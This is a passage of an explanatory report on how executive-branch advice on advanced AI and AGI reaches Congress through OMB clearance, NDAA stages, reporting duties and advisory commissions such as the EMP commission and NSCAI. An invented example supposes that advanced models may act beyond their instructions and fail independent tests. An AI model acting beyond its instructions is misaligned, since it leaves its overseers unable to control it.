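# How national-security advice on advanced AI reaches the US Congress, and what becomes of it

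## The channels from the executive branch to Congress

In the United States, officials, commissions and contractors advise the government on what very capable artificial intelligence (AI) means for national security. Their advice covers systems the armed forces already use as well as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Most of the people who read secret intelligence on foreign AI programmes, or who run the military's own, work in the executive branch under the president. Only Congress can pass a law or provide money, so advice that requires either has to reach its members and persuade them.

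Much of the advice is meant to influence the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises defence spending. Each act is named after its fiscal year, which begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year. Section 1535 of the act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 31 January 2027. Such reports are one of several channels, which differ in who controls the text and how much of it the public sees.

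### How the executive branch sends advice

The oldest channel is in Article II, section 3 of the Constitution, which directs the president to inform Congress of the state of the Union and to recommend "such Measures as he shall judge necessary and expedient". Presidents generally do this in the inaugural and State of the Union addresses, the budget and the economic report, according to *Legislative Coordination and Clearance* (Vought, 2025), a memo to agency heads from the director of the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Nobody in the executive branch can overrule a recommendation that the president has decided to make. Both chambers receive it, usually at the same time as the public. But only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, and Congress is free to ignore the recommendation.

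Below the president, agencies send Congress legislative proposals, which are drafts of statutes they want enacted. An office within the agency starts the draft. *OMB Circular No. A-19* (1979), which remains in force, requires the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to clear the draft before it leaves the executive branch. OMB circulates it to the other agencies it affects and to the relevant offices around the president. Any of them can accept it, ask for amendments or propose a complete substitute, and OMB staff try to settle the differences. If the draft conflicts with the administration's objectives, OMB withholds clearance and the agency is not allowed to send it to Congress. The circular does not require OMB to publish the drafts it blocks.

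When a draft bill clears OMB review, the agency sends it to Congress with a covering letter that repeats OMB's advice in a standard phrase. "In accord with the program of the President" means that the president will support the bill personally and in public. OMB uses "no objection" for the large number of drafts that matter mainly to the agency. "Not consistent with" means that OMB has major objections to a bill, and "not in accord" means that the president would consider a veto. The advice lapses when a new Congress convenes, every two years.

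OMB has less control over the views agencies express on bills already before Congress. Under the circular's 1979 text, an agency that disagrees with OMB about a pending bill must review its position but need not change it, so long as its report to the committee includes OMB's advice in full. Vought describes a tighter practice, in which OMB ensures that letters and testimony match administration policy and the executive branch "speaks with one voice". The circular also exempts agencies that the law requires to send Congress their views without prior clearance. When a committee or member asks an agency for help drafting a bill, the agency can supply the text without clearance if it states that the help commits nobody to a position, but it must still tell OMB about the request.

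The Pentagon conducts its own review before submitting anything to OMB. The Department of Defense's *Preparing, Processing, and Coordinating Legislation, Executive Orders, Proclamations, Views Letters, and Testimony* (2007) requires a single coordinated position on each proposal, approved by the department's general counsel. However, the civilian heads of the military services and the members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may take a recommendation to Congress on their own initiative after informing the secretary of defense.

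The cleared drafts go to the House and Senate armed services committees, which write the NDAA. The Pentagon's yearly package arrives in instalments. The Department of Defense's *DoD Legislative Proposals*, a public web page with the covering letters and the text of each proposal, lists four packages for fiscal 2027, sent between 13 April and 11 May 2026. For fiscal 2026, *DoW Legislative Proposals*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), lists twelve, the last dated 21 August 2025. The committees normally have a bill ready to amend by late April or May, so a proposal that arrives in August has missed the easiest time to get into the bill.

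Congress, rather than the executive branch, initiates the reports and briefings that are required by law. A reporting requirement names an official, a subject, a date and the recipients. For Pentagon reports, the recipients are usually the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), written for the Institute for Law and AI, traces a series of such requirements on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the policy. The fiscal 2025 act added annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act added a written notice within 30 days whenever the department waives the policy.

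Congress specifies what a required report must address, and the department writes it. If the report contains a legislative recommendation, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must clear it under Circular A-19. Circular A-11 covers budget matters, including material that answers reporting requirements (Office of Management and Budget, 2019), so a report about money can go through OMB even if it recommends no legislation. The public may not see the result, because a requirement that a report be unclassified does not require the department to publish it, and a briefing may leave no public document.

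In October 2025 the Pentagon told staff in a memo (Department of War 2025) to coordinate all dealings with Congress through its legislative affairs office, with an exception for the inspector general, the department's internal watchdog. The rule extends to congressional reporting requirements and help with drafting, as Breaking Defense reported, so it covers exchanges that Circular A-19 regulates only lightly. The department replied, in Axios' *Hegseth* (2025), that the change concerned internal processes and did not alter "how or from whom Congress receives information". That may be formally true, but a committee aide who used to telephone a programme office for a quick technical answer now has one more office to go through.

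Testimony begins with a committee's invitation. OMB clears the written statement before the hearing and, afterwards, any answers to follow-up questions that contain views on legislation. It cannot clear a witness's reply to a senator's unexpected question, which is part of the reason committees hold hearings. The public can watch unless the committee closes the session. In November 2026, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers in January, White House counsel Will Scharf told agencies to get approval from his office and the White House legislative affairs office before agreeing to appear, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026).

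Contractors write much of the government's technical analysis. The same article describes an executive order, issued later that week, that requires contractors who receive an inquiry from Congress to consult the administration, coordinate their reply and withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Those that refuse risk losing their contracts. The order covers tens of thousands of businesses. Courts enforce limits on executive privilege, the president's power to keep internal deliberations confidential, so parts of the order may be challenged in court. Until then, a contractor whose findings differ from official policy has a commercial reason to stay quiet.

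A classified annex is an attachment to a report or notice that only people with the right clearance may read. In the notice of an autonomous-weapons waiver, for example, the main document must be unclassified and must give the reason for the waiver, the system it covers and how long it will last, but the department may put further detail in an annex. Officials in the executive branch decide what is secret, and therefore how much of the argument members can use in open debate. An annex can include intelligence that would be useless once published, but no outside specialist can check it.

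Advisory commissions are temporary bodies that Congress creates by law to study a question and recommend action. The founding statute sets who appoints the members, when the commission reports and who receives the report, typically the president and Congress. The main volume of the report is usually public. How far the executive branch can interfere also depends on the statute. Circular A-19 covers independent commissions by name, but it exempts bodies with a legal duty to report without clearance and does not apply to those in the legislative branch. An agency cannot avoid clearance by having a commission publish its proposal, because the circular counts draft text for any "study group, commission, or the public" as proposed legislation.

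A commission cannot vote in Congress and soon loses its staff, so other people have to promote its ideas. In a March 2026 letter, the advocacy group With Honor Action (2026) cited the approaching sixth anniversary of a national-service commission's final report when it asked senators to fund youth and service programmes in the next NDAA. Private groups can make such requests without anyone's clearance. The letter proposed 20 provisions, two of them on AGI, with bill text in an appendix.

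### What Congress can do with it

Advice arrives at a committee, and each chamber divides subjects among its committees. The armed services committees cover the common defence, which includes rules for how the Pentagon tests its AI models. Rules for how private companies test models they sell to the public fall mostly to other committees, even if the reason for them is national security.

| Response | Who must agree | What follows |
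|---|---|---|
| Free-standing bill | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto | A law on that subject alone |
| NDAA provision | The same people, voting on one very large bill | A law, but no money |
| Appropriation | The same people, on a spending bill | Money, often with conditions |
| Report language | The committee that writes the report | An instruction that agencies usually follow; not law |
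| Hearing | Usually the committee chair | Questions on the record, in open or closed session |
| Letter | A single member | A request, with no force of law |
| Nothing | Nobody | The advice stays on file |

An authorisation permits or orders an activity and may state how much Congress thinks it should cost, but the authority to spend money comes from a separate appropriations bill, written by separate committees. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 authorised $883.7 billion without letting the Pentagon spend any of it. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) prepared a draft defence spending bill in November 2026. Its operative text begins "the following sums are appropriated" and lists amounts such as $56,052,343,000 for the pay and upkeep of Army personnel. An AI office can therefore exist in law without a budget line. Authorisations tend to predict what the appropriators will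 support, but they do not bind them.

Report language appears in a separate document that explains a committee's bill. For the spending bill, this is the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, which sets out the committee's priorities and complaints, including the slow purchase of new technology. A committee can use report language to tell the Pentagon to brief it on AI testing by a given month. The law does not require the Pentagon to comply, but it probably will, because the same committee will write next year's bill.

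An official who delivers a report to Congress has met a deadline, but no rule then requires the committee that receives it to hold a hearing or turn any recommendation into a bill. Because a reporting requirement is itself a law, members can accurately say they have legislated on a danger when they have only ordered a study of it. Basumallik and colleagues see a related risk at the Pentagon, where a committee that must report to Congress can turn into "a box-checking exercise" unless its senior members put their own time into it.

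### The NDAA, stage by stage

The cycle begins with the president's budget request, which is due around the first Monday in February but often arrives late. In 2026 it came on 3 April. The Pentagon then sends its legislative proposals, and members of Congress and outside groups submit their own. Senior officials testify on the request. Each armed services committee then drafts a separate bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

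At markup, committee members amend and vote on that draft. They start from the chair's version, or mark, so a provision already in it has an advantage over one that a member must add by amendment. The House committee works mostly in public and the Senate committee mostly behind closed doors. If an amendment touches another committee's subject, the House committee typically requires its sponsor to bring a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to review it. A single chair outside the defence committees can therefore keep an AI provision out by not signing. Committee staff also draft report language at this stage, and the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the 2026 House drafts contained both bill text and report language.

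The full House debates the bill under a rule that sets which amendments members may offer, sometimes hundreds. The Senate works by unanimous consent where it can, but if a senator objects, ending debate normally takes 60 votes. The two chambers must then approve identical text. Traditionally, a conference committee drawn mainly from the armed services committees negotiates a compromise and publishes it with a joint explanatory statement. Neither chamber can amend the conference text, so members vote on it as a whole.

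Many provisions are dropped in these negotiations, including some with wide support. A plan to preserve the records of Afghans who had worked for the US government was in a package of amendments to the Senate's fiscal 2025 bill but not in the final act, according to With Honor Action. Even provisions passed by both chambers may be dropped. The House and Senate versions of the fiscal 2027 bill both have provisions that would let the military services repair more of their own equipment. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that the chairman of the House committee doubted major reforms of this kind would make the final text.

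The finished bill goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Agencies send him confidential letters recommending one or the other. He cannot veto individual provisions. Presidents vetoed defence authorisation bills for six fiscal years between 1979 and 2021, and Congress still enacted a defence authorisation for each of those years.

That record explains why people with ideas about AI want them in this bill. Congress has passed a defence authorisation for every fiscal year since the early 1960s, though since fiscal 1977 it has become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year began. Most free-standing bills never reach a final vote. Another *Defense Primer* (2025) from the Congressional Research Service notes that many officials regard the NDAA as a possible vehicle for a range of policy matters. If a member gets a paragraph on AI into the conference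 text, it can pass with the votes of members who want a defence bill but don't care about AI. The Pentagon also buys and uses AI, so much of the subject falls within the committees' jurisdiction. Basumallik and colleagues counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal 2026.

For the same reason, the defense bill attracts unrelated measures, and the votes can be close. In June 2026 the House rejected, by 198 to 224, a rule that would also have attached a voter-eligibility measure to its fiscal 2027 bill. Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* that the bill passed the House in July by 216 to 212. Because the armed services committees write the bill, advice about AI in general tends to become advice about the Pentagon's AI, which they can legislate on without asking anyone else.

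### One recommendation, followed through

Suppose an analyst in the Pentagon's AI office concludes that some advanced models may act beyond their instructions. She drafts a sentence of law that would bar the secretary of defense from running an advanced AI model on a classified network until an independent laboratory has tested it. She asks for $30 million a year to pay for the tests. The recommendation and what happens to it are invented, but each step follows the procedures above.

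1. The general counsel collects views inside the Pentagon. The office that buys software objects to the delay. *Weakened:* the deputy secretary may now waive the test. *Dropped:* if the department cannot agree on one position, the draft stops here.
2. OMB circulates the text. Another agency fears losing its own staff to the new laboratory and proposes "the department's testers" in place of "an independent laboratory". *Weakened*, if OMB accepts the change. *Dropped*, if the White House has promised contractors faster purchases and OMB finds a conflict.
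3. The proposal reaches the armed services committees in May. *Dropped:* the chairs leave it out of their marks, and no member offers it as an amendment. *Weakened:* a member wants AI companies to share their own test results too, but that part needs a waiver from another committee's chair, who refuses.
4. The House committee keeps the ban on untested models. In closed session the Senate committee replaces it with an order to write a testing plan. *Weakened* in one chamber. A committee could also move the whole idea into report language, where it would no longer be law.
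5. On the House floor a member tries to restore the independent laboratory. The rule for the debate does not allow her amendment, so the weaker wording stands.
6. The conferees have a ban from one chamber and a plan from the other. *Weakened:* they settle on a report, due in 180 days, on whether testing is feasible. The joint explanatory statement encourages the department to test models in the meantime. *Dropped:* they could as easily have removed the provision.
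7. The president signs the act. *Weakened:* he issues a signing statement in which he reads the reporting duty narrowly. A veto would have sent the whole bill back.
8. The appropriators provide nothing for the tests. *Weakened:* the office has to pay for the study out of money it already has, and does less of it.
9. The department delivers the report on time. Its finding that two models failed a trial is in the classified annex. The committees receive it in a busy month, and no chair schedules a hearing. *Dropped*, without anybody having voted against it.

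The department has now done everything the law requires of it, and its staff may still connect an untested model to the classified network.

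## 1986 to 2017: how defence law came to require advice

Congress had been writing advisory duties into defence law for about thirty years before it began to ask for advice on AI. It tried a named adviser, annual reports, a temporary commission and a four-yearly review with outsiders to check it. Some of this advice led to changes in the law. Much of it came late, and some reports that arrived on time contained little that Congress could use.

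### The Goldwater-Nichols Act

In July 1985 President Ronald Reagan appointed a commission on defence management under David Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard and a former deputy secretary of defense. In an interim report in February 1986, the Packard Commission recommended making the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the principal military adviser to the president. The Joint Chiefs, who head the armed services, had until then advised as a group, and critics complained that they gave only advice that all the services could accept. Congress was already working on legislation when the commission made its recommendation. The House had passed its own bill in November 1985, and the Senate passed a version in May 1986.

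Reagan signed the *Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986* on 1 October 1986. Section 201 made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the principal military adviser to the president, the National Security Council and the secretary of defense, but not to Congress. If another chief submitted a different opinion, the chairman had to present it at the same time as his own. The act also required him to report at least every three years on how to divide tasks among the services, taking account of new threats, duplicated work and changes in technology, and to propose any legislation needed to change that division. The first report was due to the secretary of defense within two years, and the act did not require the secretary to pass it on to Congress.

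Section 603 requires the president to send Congress a report on national security strategy every year, on the day he submits the budget, in a classified and an unclassified version. The report must cover the country's vital interests and goals, the commitments and forces needed to deter aggression, the planned uses of American power, and whether the country's capabilities are adequate. The timing was sensible because members could read the strategy beside the budget and ask whether the budget paid for it.

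Presidents mostly kept to the yearly schedule until 2000, missing only 1989 and 1992, though the act sets no penalty for a missing report. Senator Strom Thurmond still complained in 1994, in remarks quoted by the History News Network, that the report had "generally been late" and had "seldom met the expectations" of members who helped pass the act. George W. Bush and Barack Obama each sent two reports in eight years. By the Congressional Research Service's count in *The 2015 National Security Strategy*, Congress had received 16 since 1987; yearly reports would have made 30 by the end of 2016. Congress had also required an extra report within 150 days of a new president taking office, but Bush's, due in June 2001, came out in September 2002.

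The reports were often too general to guide spending. Dale (2013), in *National Security Strategy*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, found that they did not typically rank their objectives or divide responsibility for them among agencies, and that they took no account of limits on resources. The law does not require a ranking, but without one the reports give appropriators little help in choosing between programmes.

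In section 944 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2017, Congress changed the report's form but not its required contents. Every edition up to then had been public. The president must now send the strategy in classified form and may add an unclassified summary, so a president can satisfy the law without publishing anything.

### The annual report on Chinese military power

Section 1202 of the fiscal 2000 act requires the secretary of defense to report annually on a narrower subject, China's current and future military strategy, including the probable course of its armed forces' technological development. The first report was the U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Military Power of People's Republic of China* (2000), dated 22 June 2000. The published series has no 2001 edition. The next came out on 12 July 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002), and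 editions followed every year for the next decade.

Section 1246 of the fiscal 2010 act widened the report's subject to "military and security developments" and changed its title to match. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2013) records that the secretary must supply the report in both classified and unclassified form. The unclassified version gives people outside government a regular official estimate that they can dispute and compare with the previous year's.

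The duty is mainly to describe another country's forces and intentions, not to recommend what the United States should do about them, so it is hard to connect a particular edition with a vote or a budget line. A 2002 commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that the 56-page Pentagon report mattered because it put anxieties about China's military modernisation on record, whether or not the Bush administration acted on them. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Pentagon Report* saw a more direct effect on policy debate. It argued that the Pentagon, by describing a growing threat to Taiwan, was questioning a basic assumption of American policy towards China. It also compared the series with the Reagan administration's reports on Soviet military power, which its analyst believed had led people in the Soviet Union to question their own military policies.

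Congress created a second source on the same subject, the U.S.-China Security Review Commission, in the fiscal 2001 act. The commission's 209-page first report appeared in July 2002, three days after the Pentagon's, so members could compare the department's account with one written outside it.

The China report has lasted, partly because members can add new questions to it instead of creating a new report. A 2025 House bill, H.R. 5180, would extend the reporting requirement and add to what the report must cover, and proposals for the fiscal 2027 defence bill would add AGI to the report.

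### The commission on electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes high in the atmosphere produces a burst of energy called an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), which can disable electronics over a wide area, including the power grid, telephone networks and banks. No country has suffered such an attack, so the evidence comes from physics, old nuclear tests, and judgements about what hostile governments might be able and willing to do. Advice on AGI poses a similar problem for Congress because the damage could be enormous, specialists disagree about how likely it is, and much of what is at risk belongs to civilians.

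In October 1999 a House Armed Services subcommittee took testimony on the threat from electromagnetic pulses, which was published as *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to U.S. Military and Civilian Infrastructure* (1999). The following spring Representative Roscoe Bartlett of Maryland wrote a provision for a commission on the threat into the House's defence bill, according to the Heritage Foundation's *America's Vulnerability to a Different Nuclear Threat*. The provision became Title XIV of the fiscal 2001 defence authorisation act.

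Section 1402, which the EMP Commission reprinted as its charter, required the members to assess threats from any potentially hostile state or non-state group, including those that did not yet have nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles but could acquire them within 15 years. They also had to assess the vulnerability of military "and especially civilian" systems. This wording allowed the commission to warn about a capability that no adversary had yet demonstrated, and to study power companies even though its charter was in a defence law.

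The study was due in early 2002, according to Microwave News' *Congress Urges Prompt Attention to EMP* (2004), and the House Armed Services Committee released the findings in July 2004, more than two years late. The commission concluded that EMP was one of a small number of threats that could "hold our society seriously at risk" (quoted in Spencer, *The Electromagnetic Pulse Commission Warns of an Old Threat*, 2004). William Graham, its chairman, testified to the committee on 22 July, the same day that the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 published its report. A senator opening a U.S. Senate hearing in 2005 recalled that the EMP report had received "virtually no coverage" and said he was holding the hearing to restart the discussion.

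Supporters in Congress kept raising the subject. In June 2005 a member took the executive summary to the House floor and explained the threat at length, according to the Congressional Record. He said the full report was very thick and had a large classified addendum. Congress re-established the commission in section 1052 of the fiscal 2006 act and again in section 1089 of the fiscal 2016 act, according to *50 U.S.C. Chapter 40*. The first renewal led to a volume on critical infrastructure in April 2008 and another hearing with Graham that July.

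The third round began after the original 15-year horizon had passed. The commission reached its findings independently but needed the executive branch's permission to publish them. Its members finished gathering information in June 2017 and dated their report July 2017, but the Pentagon's security reviewers did not clear it for publication until 9 April 2018 (EMP Commission, *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States*, 2018).

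Twelve years after the first report, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to include EMP in national planning and to recommend a strategy for protecting critical infrastructure. These requirements were in the fiscal 2017 act, which became law in December 2016. The commission had helped to keep the issue in front of Congress, but it doesn't deserve all the credit for the law, because Bartlett and other members had also campaigned for years. The law provided mainly for planning and research, and did not order power companies to harden the grid.

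Jurisdiction was part of the difficulty, because the commission reported through defence law but the armed services committees do not regulate electricity companies. The Congressional Research Service, in *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices*, asked what the United States was doing to protect civilian systems and raised the possibility that American vulnerability would encourage other countries to acquire nuclear weapons. That possibility is a reason to classify the details, but classification prevents the owners of the power grid from reading them.

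### The Quadrennial Defense Review and its panels

After the Cold War, Congress wanted the Pentagon to rethink what its forces were for. The department had already carried out its own reviews, including one in 1993. Congress then ordered a Quadrennial Defense Review in section 923 of the fiscal 1997 act and made the requirement permanent in the fiscal 2000 act. By 2013, according to Dale's study of that year, the secretary of defense had to look 20 years ahead in the first year of each presidential term and determine a defence strategy, the forces it needed and a budget plan to pay for them. His recommendations had to be independent of the president's budget. He had to send the report to the armed services committees the next year, no later than the budget, and address 16 specified points as well as anything else he thought appropriate. Congress did not specify whether the report should be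 secret.

The Pentagon submitted the reviews of 1997, 2001, 2006 and 2010 as required, a much better record than the White House had with its strategy. But the department avoided specifics. Congress asked for the number and type of weapons platforms the strategy would need, and the reviews rarely if ever gave them. They typically did not rank the department's objectives either. Secretaries had reason to avoid ranking, because writing that one programme matters less than another gives its opponents in Congress a quotation to use against it.

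Congress had expected this and ordered an outside check. The fiscal 1997 act created a National Defense Panel of independent experts to assess the review midway and again at the end, and to work out alternative force structures. Dale found that the panel did not do what the law asked, because it could not complete a full alternative assessment and did not try to evaluate the Pentagon's work. In December 1997 the panel published a case for "transformation", a new approach to designing the armed forces.

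Congress created a permanent independent panel in the fiscal 2007 act and gave it more detailed instructions in the fiscal 2010 act. Stephen Hadley, a former national security adviser, and William Perry, a former secretary of defense, led the panel that reported in July 2010. The panel supplied an alternative strategic assessment and recommended a force structure, but left out the cost comparison the law required. It also criticised every review since 1997 and called for replacing the review process with the Pentagon's normal planning cycles and a new planning process across several agencies.

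Congress acted on half of that advice six years later. Section 941 of the fiscal 2017 act ended the review, by then called the Defense Strategy Review, and replaced it with a National Defense Strategy every four years. Section 942 created a Commission on the National Defense Strategy. Neither provision set up the interagency process that Hadley and Perry had proposed. The Pentagon still writes a strategy every four years and outsiders examine it. The panel's criticism probably contributed to the change, but by 2016 other analysts were also complaining that politics had too much influence on the review.

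### Why the duties decay

Congress asks the Pentagon for far more reports than it did in 2000. *Defense Management* (2022), from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, gives the department's own count of new requirements, which rose from 513 in fiscal 2000 to 1,429 in fiscal 2020. The count includes briefings and requests in committee reports as well as duties written into law. A report on a remote but serious danger therefore competes for staff time with more than a thousand others, including one on air defence in Guam.

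Much of the delay comes before anyone starts writing. Officials in the Pentagon's legislative affairs office told GAO that they could take three to six months to find each requirement in the new laws and committee reports and assign it to part of the department. If Congress allows 180 days for a report, that step can use up half or all of the time. Many offices read the law themselves and start early, which saves time but duplicates the work. Officials in three parts of the department said they typically contested some of the requirements assigned to them; one put the share at 25 to 50 per cent. Congress contributes to the delay when it words a law ambiguously, which makes it harder to tell who should answer.

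When a report is overdue, the office responsible decides whether to send Congress an interim one. GAO found that the department had only limited data on its performance, including how long each step takes, so nobody can say with confidence what share of required reports arrives late. Congress had ordered the GAO review in section 1079 of the fiscal 2021 act. Elizabeth Field, who led the review, told the Federal News Network that the order perhaps reflected members' frustration with how long reports took and with a lack of transparency.

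Better figures exist for a related task, the Pentagon's review of GAO's draft reports before publication. According to GAO, the Pentagon sent 55 per cent of its comments on these drafts late between May and November 2023. It was also late with almost 70 per cent of its sensitivity reviews, which check drafts for information that should not be public. These figures don't cover reports to Congress, but they show that the department missed most of these deadlines even when an auditor was waiting.

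A report can also arrive on time and add nothing. The Pentagon's 2012 review of roles and missions, a successor to the chairman's report under Goldwater-Nichols, arrived on schedule. According to Dale, most of the text appeared to come directly from strategic guidance the department had published that January. Restating agreed policy is the safest way for an official to meet a deadline, because every office has already approved the wording and Congress has no new disagreement to ask about.

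Congress periodically ends reporting requirements in bulk. Section 602 of Goldwater-Nichols ended recurring Pentagon reports from 1 January 1987 unless the act made an exception, and the exceptions for one title of the US Code alone ran to 52 entries. *Section 1080 of the FY 2016 NDAA, Public Law 114-92* was broader, covering every Pentagon report that any annual defence authorisation act required as of 1 April 2015. Any still outstanding in November 2017, two years after the act became law, would no longer be due.

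Both laws ordered the secretary of defense to list the reports his department owed, because Congress had no complete list. In 1986 he also had to judge how useful each report was and draft changes to the law. The 2015 version asked for draft legislation to repeal the requirement for every report on the list. This is a practical way to find useless paperwork, but it lets the department be the first to argue for ending Congress's oversight of it.

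Section 1061 of the fiscal 2017 act then set 31 December 2021 as the end date for a large group of recurring reports. A House committee later explained the end date by saying that excessive reporting can cost the department more than the reports are worth and draw resources away from its main work. Wifcon, a website on government contracting, reproduces the passage. The Section 809 Panel, which Congress had set up to simplify defence purchasing, drafted a law under which any new open-ended reporting requirement would expire after five years. It also proposed delaying the 2021 date for certain reports.

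An automatic end date shifts the burden of persuading Congress from members who think a report is useless and want it repealed to members who value it and want it renewed. They must win that renewal probably in a busy year, and possibly after the member who first asked for the report has left. Reports on dangers that have not yet materialised are especially likely to lapse, because in any given year little seems to happen if they stop.

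### Which designs worked

The chairman's advisory role has lasted better than any of the documents. Congress gave the duty to a named officer who attends National Security Council meetings and can speak as soon as a question comes up. The president needs his help in a crisis whether or not a report is due. For the same reason, the role is less useful to Congress, which sees the chairman's advice mainly when it calls him to testify.

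The China report survived partly because it had a narrow subject and a regular public version. The Quadrennial Defense Review also had a firm schedule, but Congress asked the Defense Department to settle nearly every question about the armed forces in a single review. The department could answer every required point in general terms and still claim to have complied. The outside panels had a harder version of this task, because they had to design alternative forces and compare the costs without the thousands of staff the Pentagon uses for that. Both times, they left part of the work undone.

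Congress has also tried to make the secretary of defense respond to advice. From the fiscal 2000 act onwards, the chairman had to assess the risks in carrying out the national military strategy. If he found a "significant" risk, the secretary had to send Congress a plan to reduce it. This design seems well suited to advice about unlikely disasters, because the secretary cannot simply ignore the warning. But Dale found that the plans mostly described how the department would meet various threats, not how it would close the gap between what a mission needed and what the forces had. All the assessments were classified, although the law did not require it, so outsiders could not point out the omission.

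Congress chose most of the members of the later defence panels. By 2011 the senior members of the two armed services committees appointed eight of the ten, and the secretary of defense appointed two. This protected the panels' independence, but the department's small role could still cause delays. The panel for the 2014 review started late partly because Chuck Hagel, who became secretary in February 2013, needed time to appoint its leaders.

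The EMP commission got its later hearings and its two renewals because particular members of Congress kept asking for them. A commission that reports once and closes cannot count on such support, so its timing matters more. The Packard Commission reported while both chambers were working on a bill. The defence panels usually reported after the Pentagon had finished its review, when officials had little reason to reopen it. Section 942 was meant to correct this in 2016 by having the new commission give its recommendations on the Pentagon's strategic assumptions before the next review began.

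## 2018 to 2025: commissions on AI, cyberspace and biotechnology

Congress created separate commissions on AI and cyberspace in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, and one on biotechnology in the act for fiscal 2022. Members of Congress appointed at least some of the commissioners on each, which is one of the features Straus (2023) uses to define such bodies in *Congressional Commissions*, written for the Congressional Research Service. The three commissions drafted statutory text, so a member who liked a recommendation could put it into a bill without having to get it drafted first.

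### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, introduced a bill for an AI commission in March 2018. Congress adopted the idea in section 1051 of the fiscal 2019 defense authorization act, which President Donald Trump signed that August. According to the preface of its *Final Report*, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had to examine competitiveness, research, the workforce, data standards, ethics, the risks of military use and "the future evolution of AI".

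The leaders of six congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, the secretary of defense chose two and the secretary of commerce one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice-chairman. Other members included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle; Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; and senior researchers from Microsoft and Google. They knew the technology much better than most officials did, and their companies stood to gain if the government bought more of it.

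For its first year the commission met in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit, began requesting the commission's records in February 2019 and sued in September. Government lawyers argued that the commission was not an "agency" and so did not have to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument on 3 December in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

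The case then turned to whether the commission could be subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act as well as the Freedom of Information Act. The Freedom of Information Act requires an agency to hand over existing records on request, while the advisory committee law requires a body to announce its meetings in advance, open them to the public and publish its papers without being asked. In June 2020, McFadden, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, ruled in *EPIC v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that both laws applied.

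Lawfare, a website on law and national security, expected the rulings to let the public see much more of the commission's work, and they did. By March 2021 the commission had held five public plenary sessions, released more than 2,500 pages in response to records requests and posted more than 700 pages of draft material for comment. NSCAI described this as a commitment to transparency and said little about the lawsuit. The parties settled in July 2021, when EPIC claimed in Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) that it had "forced the commission to open key meetings".

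The commissioners decided early to release advice before their final report. They published an initial report in July 2019, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and quarterly recommendations in between. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) came out in March 2020 with a funding table and an appendix of legislative language, while the armed services committees were preparing their fiscal 2021 bills. Another round contained 35 recommendations, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Delivers Latest Recommendations To White House, Congress*.

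On 1 July 2020 Stefanik offered a "package of recommendations" from the commission at the House committee's markup. The amendment log of the House Armed Services Committee (2020) lists it in the first en bloc group, a batch of amendments that members vote on together. That batch also included a request for the Navy to review research on reflecting sunlight back into space. Few members can have studied every item, but they did not need to, because the text was already drafted and a committee member was sponsoring it.

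The commissioners unanimously approved their final report and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The report's 16 chapters set out the main recommendations. Separate "Blueprints for Action" listed the steps departments should take and supplied draft statutes and executive orders. The commission then planned to spend six months helping to get its proposals into the next defence bill, its executive director said in Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt then funded a private organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which hired the same executive director and continued the campaign.

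The commissioners discussed AGI in one short passage of NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021). They described it as a goal of extending AI beyond narrow areas of expertise, and judged breakthroughs to be "decades away and in no way guaranteed". They expected more general AI, if achieved, to have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security, and advised the United States to study it and work towards it. The passage contained no proposal for controlling such systems or for warning Congress if they seemed close.

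The published chapter, NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, kept the heading "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". In it, the commission warned that AI is hard to forecast, noting that few people five years earlier would have predicted software that writes almost like a person. The same caution applied to the commission's own estimate. By 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission was recommending a national AGI programme, and a year later Congress used section 1535 to order the Pentagon report on AGI.

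### What Congress enacted and what it left out

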